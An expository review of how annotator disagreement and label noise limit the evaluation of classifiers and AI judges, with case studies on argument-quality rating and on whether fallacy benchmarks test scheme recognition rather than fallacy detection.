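In these simulations no item has a correct answer, only a probability that an annotator will say "yes". These probabilities set a real ceiling on how often a model can match an annotator. If 60% of people would answer "yes" to an item and 40% "no", a model can match a randomly chosen person at most 60% of the time, by answering "yes". Two randomly chosen people agree on this item only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). In general, the chance that two people agree is a weighted average of the labels' shares, which can't be larger than the largest share. A model that gives the most common answer therefore matches a randomly chosen person at least as often as a second person would.

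The highest agreement a model can reach depends on the reference it is scored against. If 60% of a population would answer "yes" to an item and 40% would answer "no", a model that answers "yes" will always match the population's majority answer. It will match the majority of three people drawn at random from that population only about 65% of the time, because at least two of the three will sometimes answer "no".

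Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimates such limits on real data. For each item, the smallest possible error against a random annotator is 1 minus the share of the most common label, and the average over all items gives the limit for the dataset. A second limit comes from Fano's inequality, a theorem that connects error with entropy, the uncertainty about a label in bits:

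H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

Here H is the entropy of people's answers to the item, K is the number of possible labels, e is the chance that the model's answer fails to match, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. For a 60/40 split with two labels, H is 0.97 bits and the last term is zero, so e must be at least 0.4, as before. If there is a third label that nobody chooses, the inequality only shows that e is at least about 0.22, although the real minimum is still 0.4. Inoshita therefore uses the exact limit as the main one. Inoshita also reports Fano's limit, partly because entropy gives a limit for models that predict a whole distribution of answers as well.

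Both formulas require the true shares, and most datasets have only a few labels per item. If three people label each of many 60/40 items, they will be unanimous on 28% of them. Someone who treats the observed shares as the true ones will estimate the smallest possible error as 24% on average, when it is 40%.

GoEmotions, a collection of short texts labelled for emotion, has about 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, Inoshita estimated the smallest possible error as 0.258 from the observed shares of annotators choosing each label, and 0.391 after correcting for small samples. The tested classifier had an error of 0.388, so about a third of its errors were avoidable under the lower estimate and none under the higher one.

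The comparison can also be circular, because chance variation in a few labels can affect both the ceiling and the score. To avoid this, Inoshita split each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier. With three annotators, two are used for the ceiling and one for the score. Inoshita also estimated how much of the disagreement was noise and removed it. Depending on these choices, the estimated share of the classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. A share above 1 is impossible, so Inoshita treats it as a sign of a problem with the estimate, the data or the scoring. The only conclusion that held up in all the checks was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable for these annotators and labels, which is a much weaker claim than that the classifier has reached the human ceiling.

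### What agreement says about the annotators

Many items have a correct answer that nobody has recorded. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) showed that, for such items, agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on their accuracy. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right. If one annotator is no less likely to be right when the other is, that probability is at least the product of their accuracies. Two equally accurate annotators who agree on 68% of items can therefore be right on at most √0.68, or 82.5%, of them. In the earlier example, they were right on 80%.

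For annotators of unequal skill, the strict version of the bound also includes each annotator's perfect agreement with herself. This raises the limit to 88.7% for three annotators who agree pairwise on 68% of items. Xu and colleagues also use a tighter version without those terms, but it can fail when there are few annotators. For example, an annotator who is always right and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 60% of items. The tighter formula would cap their average accuracy at 77%, but it is actually 80%.

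Xu and colleagues compare a model with human annotators by using the model's agreement with the combined human labels as a lower limit on its accuracy. This works if, on items where the combined label is wrong, the model gives the correct answer more often than it repeats the mistake. A model whose lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit must be more accurate than the average annotator. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the annotators' strict upper limit was 0.904, and SemBERT, a model from 2020, scored 0.919. On SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative, the strict limit was 0.960 and StructBERT scored 0.971. The confidence that the model was really better was above 0.999 for SemBERT, which was tested on 10,000 items, but at most 0.62 for StructBERT, which was tested on only 1,821.

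Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on 200 pictures of coloured shapes, 100 for each of two tasks. Ten annotators and several models had to find the most common colour or shape. The correct answers were known, and the assumptions held. But mistakes in counting shapes are probably more random than mistakes in judging an argument, so the assumption about repeated mistakes is more likely to fail on language.

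### When annotators share mistakes

Suppose that 10% of the items mislead every annotator, such as reasoning steps with a mistake so natural that everyone misses it. Each annotator still gets 80% of all items right, and so must get eight out of nine of the remaining items right. Assume that annotators' errors on those remaining items are independent.

| Agreement between | All mistakes independent | 10% of items mislead everyone |
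|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 68% | 82.2% |
| Perfect model and one annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Perfect model and majority of three | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Model with 90% accuracy and majority of three | 81.7% | 96.9% |

In the last row, the right-hand figure is for a model that gets every misleading item wrong and every other item right. This model scores ten points higher than the perfect model because it repeats the annotators' mistakes. The annotators are no more accurate than before, but they agree more, and a perfect model now scores below their agreement with each other. Adding annotators would bring the perfect model's score against the majority closer to 90%, but never above it. Xu and colleagues' method would also fail here, because it would treat 96.9% as a lower limit on the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time.

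The way annotators work can lead them to make the same mistakes. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) discusses projects in which both annotators correct the output of the same program. In an early study of this kind, agreement was 92.8 among people who labelled parts of speech from scratch and 96.5 among those who corrected a program's labels. Some of the increase may come from fewer slips, but some probably comes from program errors that both people left uncorrected.

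AI judges have the same problem. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and models, starts from the finding that such judges often make similar errors. Shared training data and instructions can make this worse, so several judgments may contain little independent evidence. By a standard formula for averages, five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above two.

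A high score against human labels is therefore ambiguous. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human judgments on 20 datasets. Their "upper bound" was the agreement between single annotators and the combined judgment of all annotators. Most scores were well below it, but GPT-4o's ratings of recipes had a correlation of 0.78 with the human judgments, above the upper bound of 0.65. A model has also outscored pairs of people when judging the persuasiveness of arguments. GPT-4o may have judged the recipes more consistently than individual people, or it may have shared a bias with them. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that similar biases can make models and people appear to agree. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, describes shared errors as a limitation of every test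 that relies on human labels.

The best remedy is a set of answers from another source. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of known correct answers where possible. For reasoning, these could come from calculations or formal proofs that a computer can check.

The pattern of mistakes can matter more than their number even outside model comparisons. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three annotators who recorded adverse events in a treatment group and a control group. The least accurate annotator made random errors, and its labels gave an estimated treatment effect of 0.62. The other two were more accurate, but each missed events in only one group, and their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

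### How noise limits measurement

Random mistakes are less dangerous because, on average, they leave the ranking of models intact. If a random 20% of the labels in a yes/no test are wrong, a model with accuracy m will score 0.2 + 0.6m. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 77%. Anyone who knows the error rate can work back to the real accuracies.

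But the gap between the models has shrunk from five points to three, and scores near 75% vary more from sample to sample than scores near 95%. If each model had its own test set, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 430 items per model with correct labels, or about 3,200 with noisy ones. Testing both models on the same items requires fewer items. If the better model gets everything right that the weaker one does, about 150 items are enough with correct labels and about 430 with noisy ones.

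Resnik and Lin were partly right, because noisy labels do limit what a test of a given size can measure. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman give an example from part-of-speech tagging, where eight programs scored between 97.10% and 97.33% on the same standard test. Even though the test has about 130,000 words, they doubt that every reported improvement would be significant after allowing for label noise.

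A team can reduce the noise by keeping only the items on which its annotators agree, but two annotators are rarely enough. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that if two people label 1,000 items, they can disagree on at most 33 for the remaining items to be 95% clean with 95% confidence. That requires a kappa of 0.93, which few projects on reasoning reach. Adding annotators makes accidental agreement rarer. If 200 of the 1,000 items are so hard that people in effect toss a coin, two annotators will agree by accident on about 100, three on about 50 and five on 12 or 13.

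### More items or more labels per item

A team that can pay for a fixed number of labels has to choose between more items and more labels for each item. In the example of the 90% and 95% models, three labels per item reduce the share of wrong majority labels from 20% to 10.4%. Each model then needs about 1,360 items instead of 3,200, but that takes about 4,100 labels, so labeling more items once costs less. The exception is a test whose items are expensive to produce, such as problems that experts have to write.

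Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice with simulations fitted to real labels. Model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the human annotators, and Model B draws from that distribution with 30% noise mixed in. The researchers looked for the smallest budget at which a significance test detects that A is better. They used two metrics: accuracy, which compares the model's most common answer with the people's, and total variation, which adds up the differences between the model's and the people's shares for every possible answer. The table gives the smallest budget and the number of labels per item that worked best with it.

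| Human labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness (D3code) | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 labels, 1 per item | 250 labels, 40 per item |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 labels, 100 per item | 250 labels, 240 per item |

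For accuracy, one or two labels per item were best on four of the five sets. Total variation requires far more labels per item, because a few give only a rough estimate of how people's answers are distributed.

But the high numbers should not be taken literally. A budget of 1,000 labels at 120 per item covers about eight comments, and 250 labels at 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because Model B has the same kind of weakness throughout. A real model may fail on only one kind of argument, and a test with eight items could easily miss that failure. The best number of labels per item also depends on the statistic. For total variation, it fell to between one and eight when Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the smallest p-value. They have not yet tested their recommendations by collecting new data.

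*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier simulation that used ratings on a scale. Even with 1,000 items, at least 25 people had to rate each one before the average size of the two models' errors differed significantly. When the researchers instead counted the items on which one model came closer to the human average than the other, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. Extra ratings helped less because a small change in an item's average rating often doesn't change which model is closer.

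Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough if a team divides them well. This is reasonable advice for tests that compare whole distributions of answers, but for tests of accuracy against a majority label, one label per item mostly worked best in their simulations.

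The exact numbers remain uncertain, partly because Homan and colleagues treated the ratings of different items as independent. One person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for individual annotators. In one of its comparisons, with a budget of 1,000 labels, changing the resampling method lowered the number of labels needed per item from 100 to 40.

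## Argument quality: consistent models and divided readers

Argument quality has several dimensions, because an argument can be sound without being persuasive, or vice versa. A 2017 taxonomy by Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues has three main dimensions, eleven narrower ones and a rating of overall quality, for a total of 15.

| Dimension | What the annotator judges | Narrower dimensions |
|---|---|---|
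| Cogency | Whether acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises support the conclusion | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness | Whether the argument persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | Whether the argument helps to resolve the disagreement | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

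An engineer's warning that an old bridge could collapse is clearly relevant to whether a city should close it. Careful readers can disagree about whether the warning is sufficient, because they may differ on how likely a collapse must be before the city should act. Effectiveness depends even more on the reader, since the argument can persuade half the town without the other half being mistaken.

Annotators either score each argument singly, often on a scale of three or five points, or choose the better of two. Single scores work only if annotators use the scale alike. A strict reader and a lenient one can give the same argument a 2 and a 4, yet choose the same argument from a pair. To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ and assumes that

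P(argument i beats argument j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The method produces a single ranking even when readers disagree strongly, because a split vote only moves the strengths closer together.

### Three experts, 108 students and two models

Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of language models on this task in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* They used 320 short arguments from online debates on 16 topics, such as whether television is better than books. Three experts had already rated each argument as low, medium or high on all 15 dimensions. The researchers recruited 108 undergraduates with no background in the field, gave them simplified definitions, and assigned ten arguments to each. They also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rate every argument at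 least three times, and treated each run as a separate annotator.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each group. The models' figures are for prompts with the experts' definitions.

| Dimension | Students | Experts | GPT-3.5 runs | PaLM 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local relevance | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
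| Reasonableness | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| All dimensions together | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The human agreement figures are low, and they probably overstate how much annotators agree. The three experts were chosen from a pool of seven for their agreement in a pilot study. Where an argument had more than three student ratings, the researchers kept the three that gave the highest alpha.

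The same low alpha can reflect different amounts of agreement. On global sufficiency, which concerns rebutting counterarguments, the experts gave identical ratings to 136 arguments, more than on any other dimension. Alpha was still only 0.17, probably because most of these short comments rebut nothing and received the same low rating, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was also 0.17 on appropriateness, but the experts were unanimous on only 53 arguments.

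### Repeatability and validity

PaLM 2's alpha of 0.98 measures repeatability, which is how often the same input produces the same rating. It does not measure validity, which is whether the rating captures the intended quality. For example, an AI judge that always picks the longer of two arguments will give the same answer on every run. If readers favour the longer argument in 55% of pairs, the judge will match their choices 55% of the time, regardless of how many runs are added.

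Repeatability also depends on settings that have little to do with the arguments being rated. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues ran both models at a low temperature, which reduces randomness in the output. PaLM 2's alpha fell from 0.98 to 0.78 when they also asked it to explain its ratings. They acknowledge that nobody has shown repeated runs can stand in for different annotators.

Counting repeated runs of one model as separate annotators can make a group look more reliable than it is. Adding one PaLM 2 rating to the three experts' ratings lowered alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, but adding five raised it to 0.50. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues take the increase as evidence that models are useful additional annotators. A simpler explanation is that the increase comes from the model agreeing with itself. Three experts and five runs form 28 pairs: 3 of two experts, 15 of an expert and a run, and 10 of two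 runs. If alpha is about 0.40 for the expert pairs, 0.34 for the mixed pairs and 0.77 for the run pairs, the average is 0.50, even though the model agrees with the experts less than they agree with one another.

A direct comparison with people covered only arguments that all three experts, or all three students, had rated the same. PaLM 2 reached an alpha of 0.71 with human ratings on its best dimensions, but GPT-3.5 systematically disagreed with the experts on both kinds of sufficiency. The comparison left out the arguments that divided the annotators, so even the good results are little evidence of how the models rate those.

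A model judge's scores can closely track the length of the arguments it compares. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 arguments for a ban on single-use plastics and had GPT-5-mini compare them in 50,000 random pairs. Length alone explained 48% of the variation in the resulting Bradley–Terry scores. This does not prove that the model rewards length itself, because a longer argument may contain better reasons. When the program that wrote the arguments was free to reorganize its material, length explained only 20%. For later comparisons, the researchers matched arguments by length to remove the effect of length.

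### Newer models

Later studies show the same gap between repeatability and agreement with people. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026), 12 open-weight models compared 13,952 pairs of arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, which correspond to the three main dimensions above. They could answer "A", "B" or "tie". At most 7.75% of a model's labels changed between runs. The best model, Llama-70B, matched the human choice on 53% of pairs. Always answering "A" would have matched it on 47%, and random answers on 36%. (The paper also reports a kappa of 0.49 for Llama-70B, but its calculation gives random answers a kappa of 0.29 when they should be near 0, so the percentages are a better guide.)

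The smaller models were generally more stable but less accurate than the larger ones. Mistral-22B tended to answer "B" whatever the arguments were. It still matched people on about 43% of pairs, because they often chose "B" too, but its ranking of the arguments correlated slightly negatively with the human ranking. Only one person judged each pair, so how much better any model could have done is unknown.

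Scores on other tests have the same weakness. Ajjour and colleagues tested models on five argumentation skills and found quality assessment the hardest. Larger models did only slightly better on it than smaller ones, and GPT-4.1 reached an average macro F1 of 0.44 to 0.48, depending on the prompt. One of the tasks takes its gold labels from the ratings by Wachsmuth's experts, so some answers marked wrong may be ones that one of the three experts would have given.

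These models are all fairly old, but newer ones show the same gap. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated the analyses against the court's own reasoning. Alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students, but the models' ratings tracked the students' average only weakly (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues call the models "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation".

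The students were less divided than the 0.09 suggests. Most of their ratings fell near the top of the five-point scale, and when ratings vary so little, even small differences can make the agreement score low. For both comprehensiveness and conciseness, the students' average ratings ranked the three prompts given to GPT-5.4 in the same order as the models' average ratings did. The ratings may therefore be useful for comparing prompts over many cases, even though they are poor evidence about a single analysis.

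### Which argument is more persuasive?

Human annotators still disagree when they only have to choose between two arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two legal experts saw pairs of AI-written arguments for the same side of a case and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, or 56%. AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither expert ranked that model last.

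Bamberger and colleagues found the same rate of agreement among ordinary readers, with many more people per pair. They selected 50 pairs of arguments for the plastics ban and recruited participants in the United States, 288 of whom passed the attention checks. Each person read 10 pairs and chose the more persuasive argument in each, so about 58 people judged each pair. Two people judging the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority on 72.0% of pairs.

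Both figures can be true for the same reason as with the simulated annotators. When readers are divided, a model that usually picks the more popular answer can match the majority more often than two readers match each other.

The 72.0% and 56.0% figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a majority of dozens of people and the second measures agreement with one person. Individual readers agreed with the same majority 65.2% of the time on average, which reduces the model's lead from 16 points to about 7. Even this smaller lead is uncertain, because 72.0% is 36 of only 50 pairs, and the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 84%.

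Bamberger and colleagues also ran a leave-one-annotator-out comparison, which checks, for each pair a person judged, whether the model's choice or that person's had more support among the other readers. The model's choice had at least as much support in 84.1% of these comparisons. The method is fair in that it measures the model and the person against the same readers, but it counts ties in the model's favour.

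With only two possible answers, the model falls short only when the person is with the majority and the model is not. That happened in the remaining 15.9% of comparisons. Together with the 72.0% and the 65.2%, this is enough to estimate the other cases:

| | Person with the majority | Person with the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the majority | 49.3% | 22.7% |
| Model with the minority | 15.9% | 12.1% |

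The model and the person made the same choice in about 61% of comparisons, and these ties make up most of the 84.1%. The model alone chose the more popular side in 22.7% of comparisons, and the person alone did in 15.9%. A second human reader in the model's place would have scored about 78%, and a coin flip about 67%. The table's fairest equivalent of the 56.0% is the model's rate of agreement with a single person, which was about 61%. GPT-5-mini was therefore probably a little better than a typical reader at predicting what other readers would choose on this topic.

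The size of the model's preferences was less informative about whether people would agree. People agreed on 58.3% of the pairs with a large gap in Bradley–Terry scores, computed from the model's earlier comparisons, and on 58.4% of the pairs with a small gap.

The readers' choices are the natural standard for effectiveness, although picking the more persuasive argument is not the same as being persuaded by it. These choices are a weaker standard for cogency, because most readers may prefer an argument whose premises don't support its conclusion. A model that made the same mistake would then score well.

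### Grading by critical questions

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (September 2026) proposes grading a model's moral reasoning by how well it withstands critical questions, the standard challenges to an argument of a given scheme, rather than by whether its answer is right. The study asked nine models to reach and justify a verdict on each of 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme of each argument and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma, and the model answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then scored the answers, individually and as a whole, for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. The study put the model's earlier reasoning, where available, through the same questioning separately.

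Two models can reach opposite verdicts and both score well, so people don't have to agree on questions such as whether a doctor should lie to a frightened patient. A critical question is also narrower than a request to rate cogency from 1 to 3, so its answers may be easier to judge, but someone still has to decide whether each answer is good enough.

The two AI judges agreed on 89.6% of defences about whether the defence had failed on any criterion. Since only 18.2% of the scores were failures, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65. The judges also agreed least where it mattered most. For most models, failures were rare and the judges differed on fewer than 5% of defences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, which accounted for two thirds of all failures, each failed about half the time, and on their defences the judges differed in 29% and 30% of cases. Kappa for these two models is only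 about 0.4. (Some of the trouble with Llama came from answers in the wrong format.)

Humans reviewed only the 352 defences on which the judges disagreed, so the review could not reveal mistakes that the judges shared. The study also does not report how closely the human scorers agreed. There is reason to expect low agreement, because the failures and disputes were concentrated in sufficiency, the criterion on which Wachsmuth's experts had alphas of 0.27 for single arguments and 0.17 for the rebuttal of counterarguments.

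Hedging shows why sufficiency is hard to score. Words such as "might" and "could" made up 1.3% of the text in defences that scored low on support for their claims, and 0.9% in the others. Suppose a model concludes that the doctor must tell the truth, then adds under questioning that she might wait until the patient is calmer. One scorer could read this as a sensible qualification and another as evasion. The scoring rules count it as narrowing the claim, but they don't specify whether the model was right to do so.

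The method therefore still needs human agreement, but on the scoring of the answers rather than on the verdict. This helps a great deal with some failures, since people can probably agree that a defence contradicts itself. The study found 144 such cases, about 2% of the scored defences. Many more failures depend on whether the defence is sufficient. For these, several people would have to score the same answers independently, including answers on which the AI judges agree, to establish whether readers disagree less under the new standard than under the old one.

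## Fallacies: agreed labels that test the wrong ability

Scores on argument quality are hard to interpret because readers disagree about the labels. Tests of fallacy detection would have a further problem even if every annotator agreed, because they contain almost none of the items needed to test whether a model can tell good reasoning from bad.

### A sound and an unsound appeal to an expert

On Walton's account, a fallacy is an argument that follows a scheme but fails one of its critical questions. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, wrote a sound and an unsound example of each of seven schemes. These are their two arguments from expert opinion:

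| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Prof Whittaker is a professor of virology | Stephen Hawking was an expert on AI |
| Assertion | She or he said that viruses can spread by sneezing | He said that AI could end the human race |
| Is the source an expert in this subject? | Yes | No, he was a physicist |

The two arguments have the same form, so a reader has to know who Hawking was to see the difference. His conclusion may still be true, but his word is weak support for it.

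Other papers define fallacies differently. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail the conclusion. Taken literally, this makes the virologist's argument a fallacy too, since virologists can be wrong about viruses. *CoCoLoFa* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) counts an appeal to a real expert as a fallacy if it offers no other evidence. Its example is that evolution is true because Richard Dawkins, a leading evolutionary biologist, says so. *The Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay in Persuasion, argues that every named fallacy closely resembles reasoning that is legitimate in some contexts, and that strong and weak arguments usually lie on a continuum.

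### How two benchmarks got their labels

CoCoLoFa contains 7,706 comments on news articles. Yeh and colleagues had 143 crowd workers write these comments rather than find fallacies in existing text, and GPT-4 suggested improvements. The workers were usually told to include one of eight fallacies. The label therefore records what the writer was told to do, not how a reader judged the comment.

Two experts with doctorates in linguistics then labelled 237 of the comments. The kappa between them averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.21 for *hasty generalization* to 0.74 for *appeal to worse problems*. They disagreed mostly about whether a comment contained a fallacy, and less often about which one. For example, one comment on abortion law said that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because "that's what democracy is about". One expert labelled this a fallacy, and the other thought it was a valid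 point about the meaning of democracy. The experts also found 12 comments that looked like fallacies but were valid, because the writer had used the scheme correctly.

Agreement was lower on comments that people had written for their own reasons. Two experts labelled 250 comments from the *New York Times*, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.22. GPT-4o's F1 for detecting fallacies was 0.79 when a comment counted as fallacious if either expert said it was, and 0.65 when both had to agree.

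For MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues labelled 200 texts themselves. They discussed each fallacious passage and either settled on one label or accepted several. One of their examples is the argument that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will win the next one. This could be *false causality*, if the earlier win has no influence on the later one, or *causal oversimplification*, if it has some influence but other factors matter. A model gets credit for either label, in proportion to how well it marks the passage. The team could also accept "no fallacy" as an alternative, so that a model loses nothing by skipping the passage.

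Four other people labelled 20 of the texts. On average, their F1 against MAFALDA's labels was 0.749 for whether there was a fallacy, but only 0.186 for its exact type and location. When one of the four people's labels were the standard instead, the others scored at most 0.144. Helwe and colleagues take this as evidence that their own labels are better. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because MAFALDA's labels accept several answers, which makes them easier to match.

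Agreement can also hide a bias that annotators share. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people rate the logical accuracy of CoCoLoFa comments from 1 to 5. Each person was shown comments labelled as human-written, comments labelled as AI-written, or comments with no label. The fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Ratings of the other comments hardly changed. Annotators who all saw the human label would have been too lenient as a group. Three language models gave much the same ratings whatever the label.

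### A test that a scheme recognizer could pass

A fallacy detector has to decide whether an argument is fallacious and name the fallacy. Models that Yeh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa did both well on its test set, with an F1 of 0.86 for detection and 0.87 for naming. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* argues that such scores mostly reflect the ability used for naming, which is recognizing an argument's scheme.

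Suppose a program recognizes schemes perfectly but doesn't check whether an argument uses its scheme well, so it labels every appeal to an expert a fallacy. CoCoLoFa's test set has 481 comments with a fallacy and 317 without. If one in 30 of the comments without a fallacy is a sound argument whose scheme matches one of the eight fallacies, the program will wrongly flag about 11 comments and still have an F1 of 0.99 for detecting fallacies.

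The figure of one in 30 comes from the study itself. Two annotators sorted 183 items that four benchmarks treat as free of fallacies:

| Benchmark | Sound, on a matching scheme | Other arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit comments | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario (a game) | 0 | 21 | 39 |
| All | 3 | 95 | 85 |

Nearly all of the agreement behind the annotators' kappa of 0.74 concerned the two large categories. For a rare category, a more useful measure is specific agreement:

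specific agreement = 2 × (items both annotators put in the category) / (first annotator's uses + second annotator's uses)

Agreement was only 0.50 for sound arguments on a matching scheme, the category the study is about. When one annotator used this label, the other used it for the same item half the time.

This makes the count of three unreliable, but such items are still rare. A specific agreement of 0.50 means that for every item both annotators put in the category, there were two that only one of them put there. If the items they agreed on kept their labels, both annotators chose this category for at most three items, so at most nine of the 183 items (5%) were put in it by either annotator.

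### Writing the missing items

To get enough sound arguments on matching schemes, the study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write one for each fallacious comment, with the same topic, scheme and conclusion. For example, if a comment cited a talk-show host on climate change, the new argument could cite a climatologist. A second model, DeepSeek, removed arguments that no longer matched the scheme or the conclusion, which left 655 based on CoCoLoFa. Three people checked 72 of the arguments that passed, including 16 based on Reddit comments, and found 67 of the 72 sound.

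The main classifier was ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on CoCoLoFa. It flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's original valid comments as fallacies, but 58.9% of the new sound arguments. It also flagged 56.6% of the 53 CoCoLoFa-based arguments that people had confirmed as sound.

The new arguments might have been harder for some other reason, such as their machine-written style. As a control, Gemini also wrote an argument on the same topic as each comment but with a different scheme. In the climate example, this could be a generalization from a large set of measurements. If style were the whole explanation, the classifier should assign the original comment's fallacy to both kinds of argument about equally often.

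| Items | Flagged as any fallacy | Flagged as the original comment's fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments, same scheme | 58.9% | about 41% |
| New arguments, different scheme | 93.5% | 0.4% |

The difference in the last column averaged 40.9 percentage points across the eight fallacies. The classifier gave 85.9% of the different-scheme arguments the fallacy label that corresponds to their new scheme, so it usually labeled a well-supported generalization a "hasty generalization".

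The two sets differ in more than scheme, contrary to what the study says. Only the instructions for the different-scheme arguments told Gemini to check that a reader would recognize the new scheme. DeepSeek also never checked whether the different-scheme arguments were sound, and people confirmed only 31 of the 40 they examined. These differences may explain why the classifier gave the matching fallacy label to 85.9% of one set and only about 41% of the other. If it had responded to scheme alone, the two rates should have been similar. The control does show that the classifier was not assigning fallacy labels to machine-written text arbitrarily, since its choice of label closely followed the scheme.

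### The same test with language models

The researchers repeated the test with three language models that had no special training on fallacies. The models chose a fallacy or "none" without reasoning first.

| Model | Original valid items flagged | New sound items flagged | Same-scheme minus different-scheme, flagged as original fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
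| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

The last column shows the same pattern as the trained classifier, except that Qwen flagged the two kinds of valid item about equally often. When the researchers asked only whether the argument contained a fallacy, all three models flagged the new sound arguments *less* often than the original valid items, by 7.7 points for Sonnet, 33.2 for Haiku and 25.6 for Qwen.

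The researchers reply that the false-alarm rate depends on the prompt and the model, while the comparison between the two sets of new arguments gives the same result for every model. That comparison shows that the models recognize schemes, which a good detector must also do. If a model wrongly flags a sound appeal to an expert, *appeal to authority* is the natural label. How often a model flags sound arguments is a better test of whether it can judge soundness, and the yes/no question measures this more directly. The case against the language models is therefore weaker than the case against the trained classifier.

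### Objections and replies

A classifier trained on one kind of text often does worse on another, which could explain the gap. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on Reddit comments and tested it on new arguments based on Reddit comments. It flagged 5.7% of the original valid comments and 62.0% of the new sound ones, a larger gap than before.

They also searched the benchmarks for existing sound arguments that used matching schemes. Annotators confirmed 10 of 25 promising candidates, and the three from the sample brought the total to 13. The CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 7 of the 13, compared with 21 of 110 other arguments. This is the best evidence that the effect does not depend on machine-written items, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 77%. The researchers acknowledge that 58.9% is not an estimate of how often a detector would raise false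 alarms in ordinary use. The effect did not appear for one fallacy in Argotario, *hasty generalization*, where only 3 of 44 new sound arguments were flagged.

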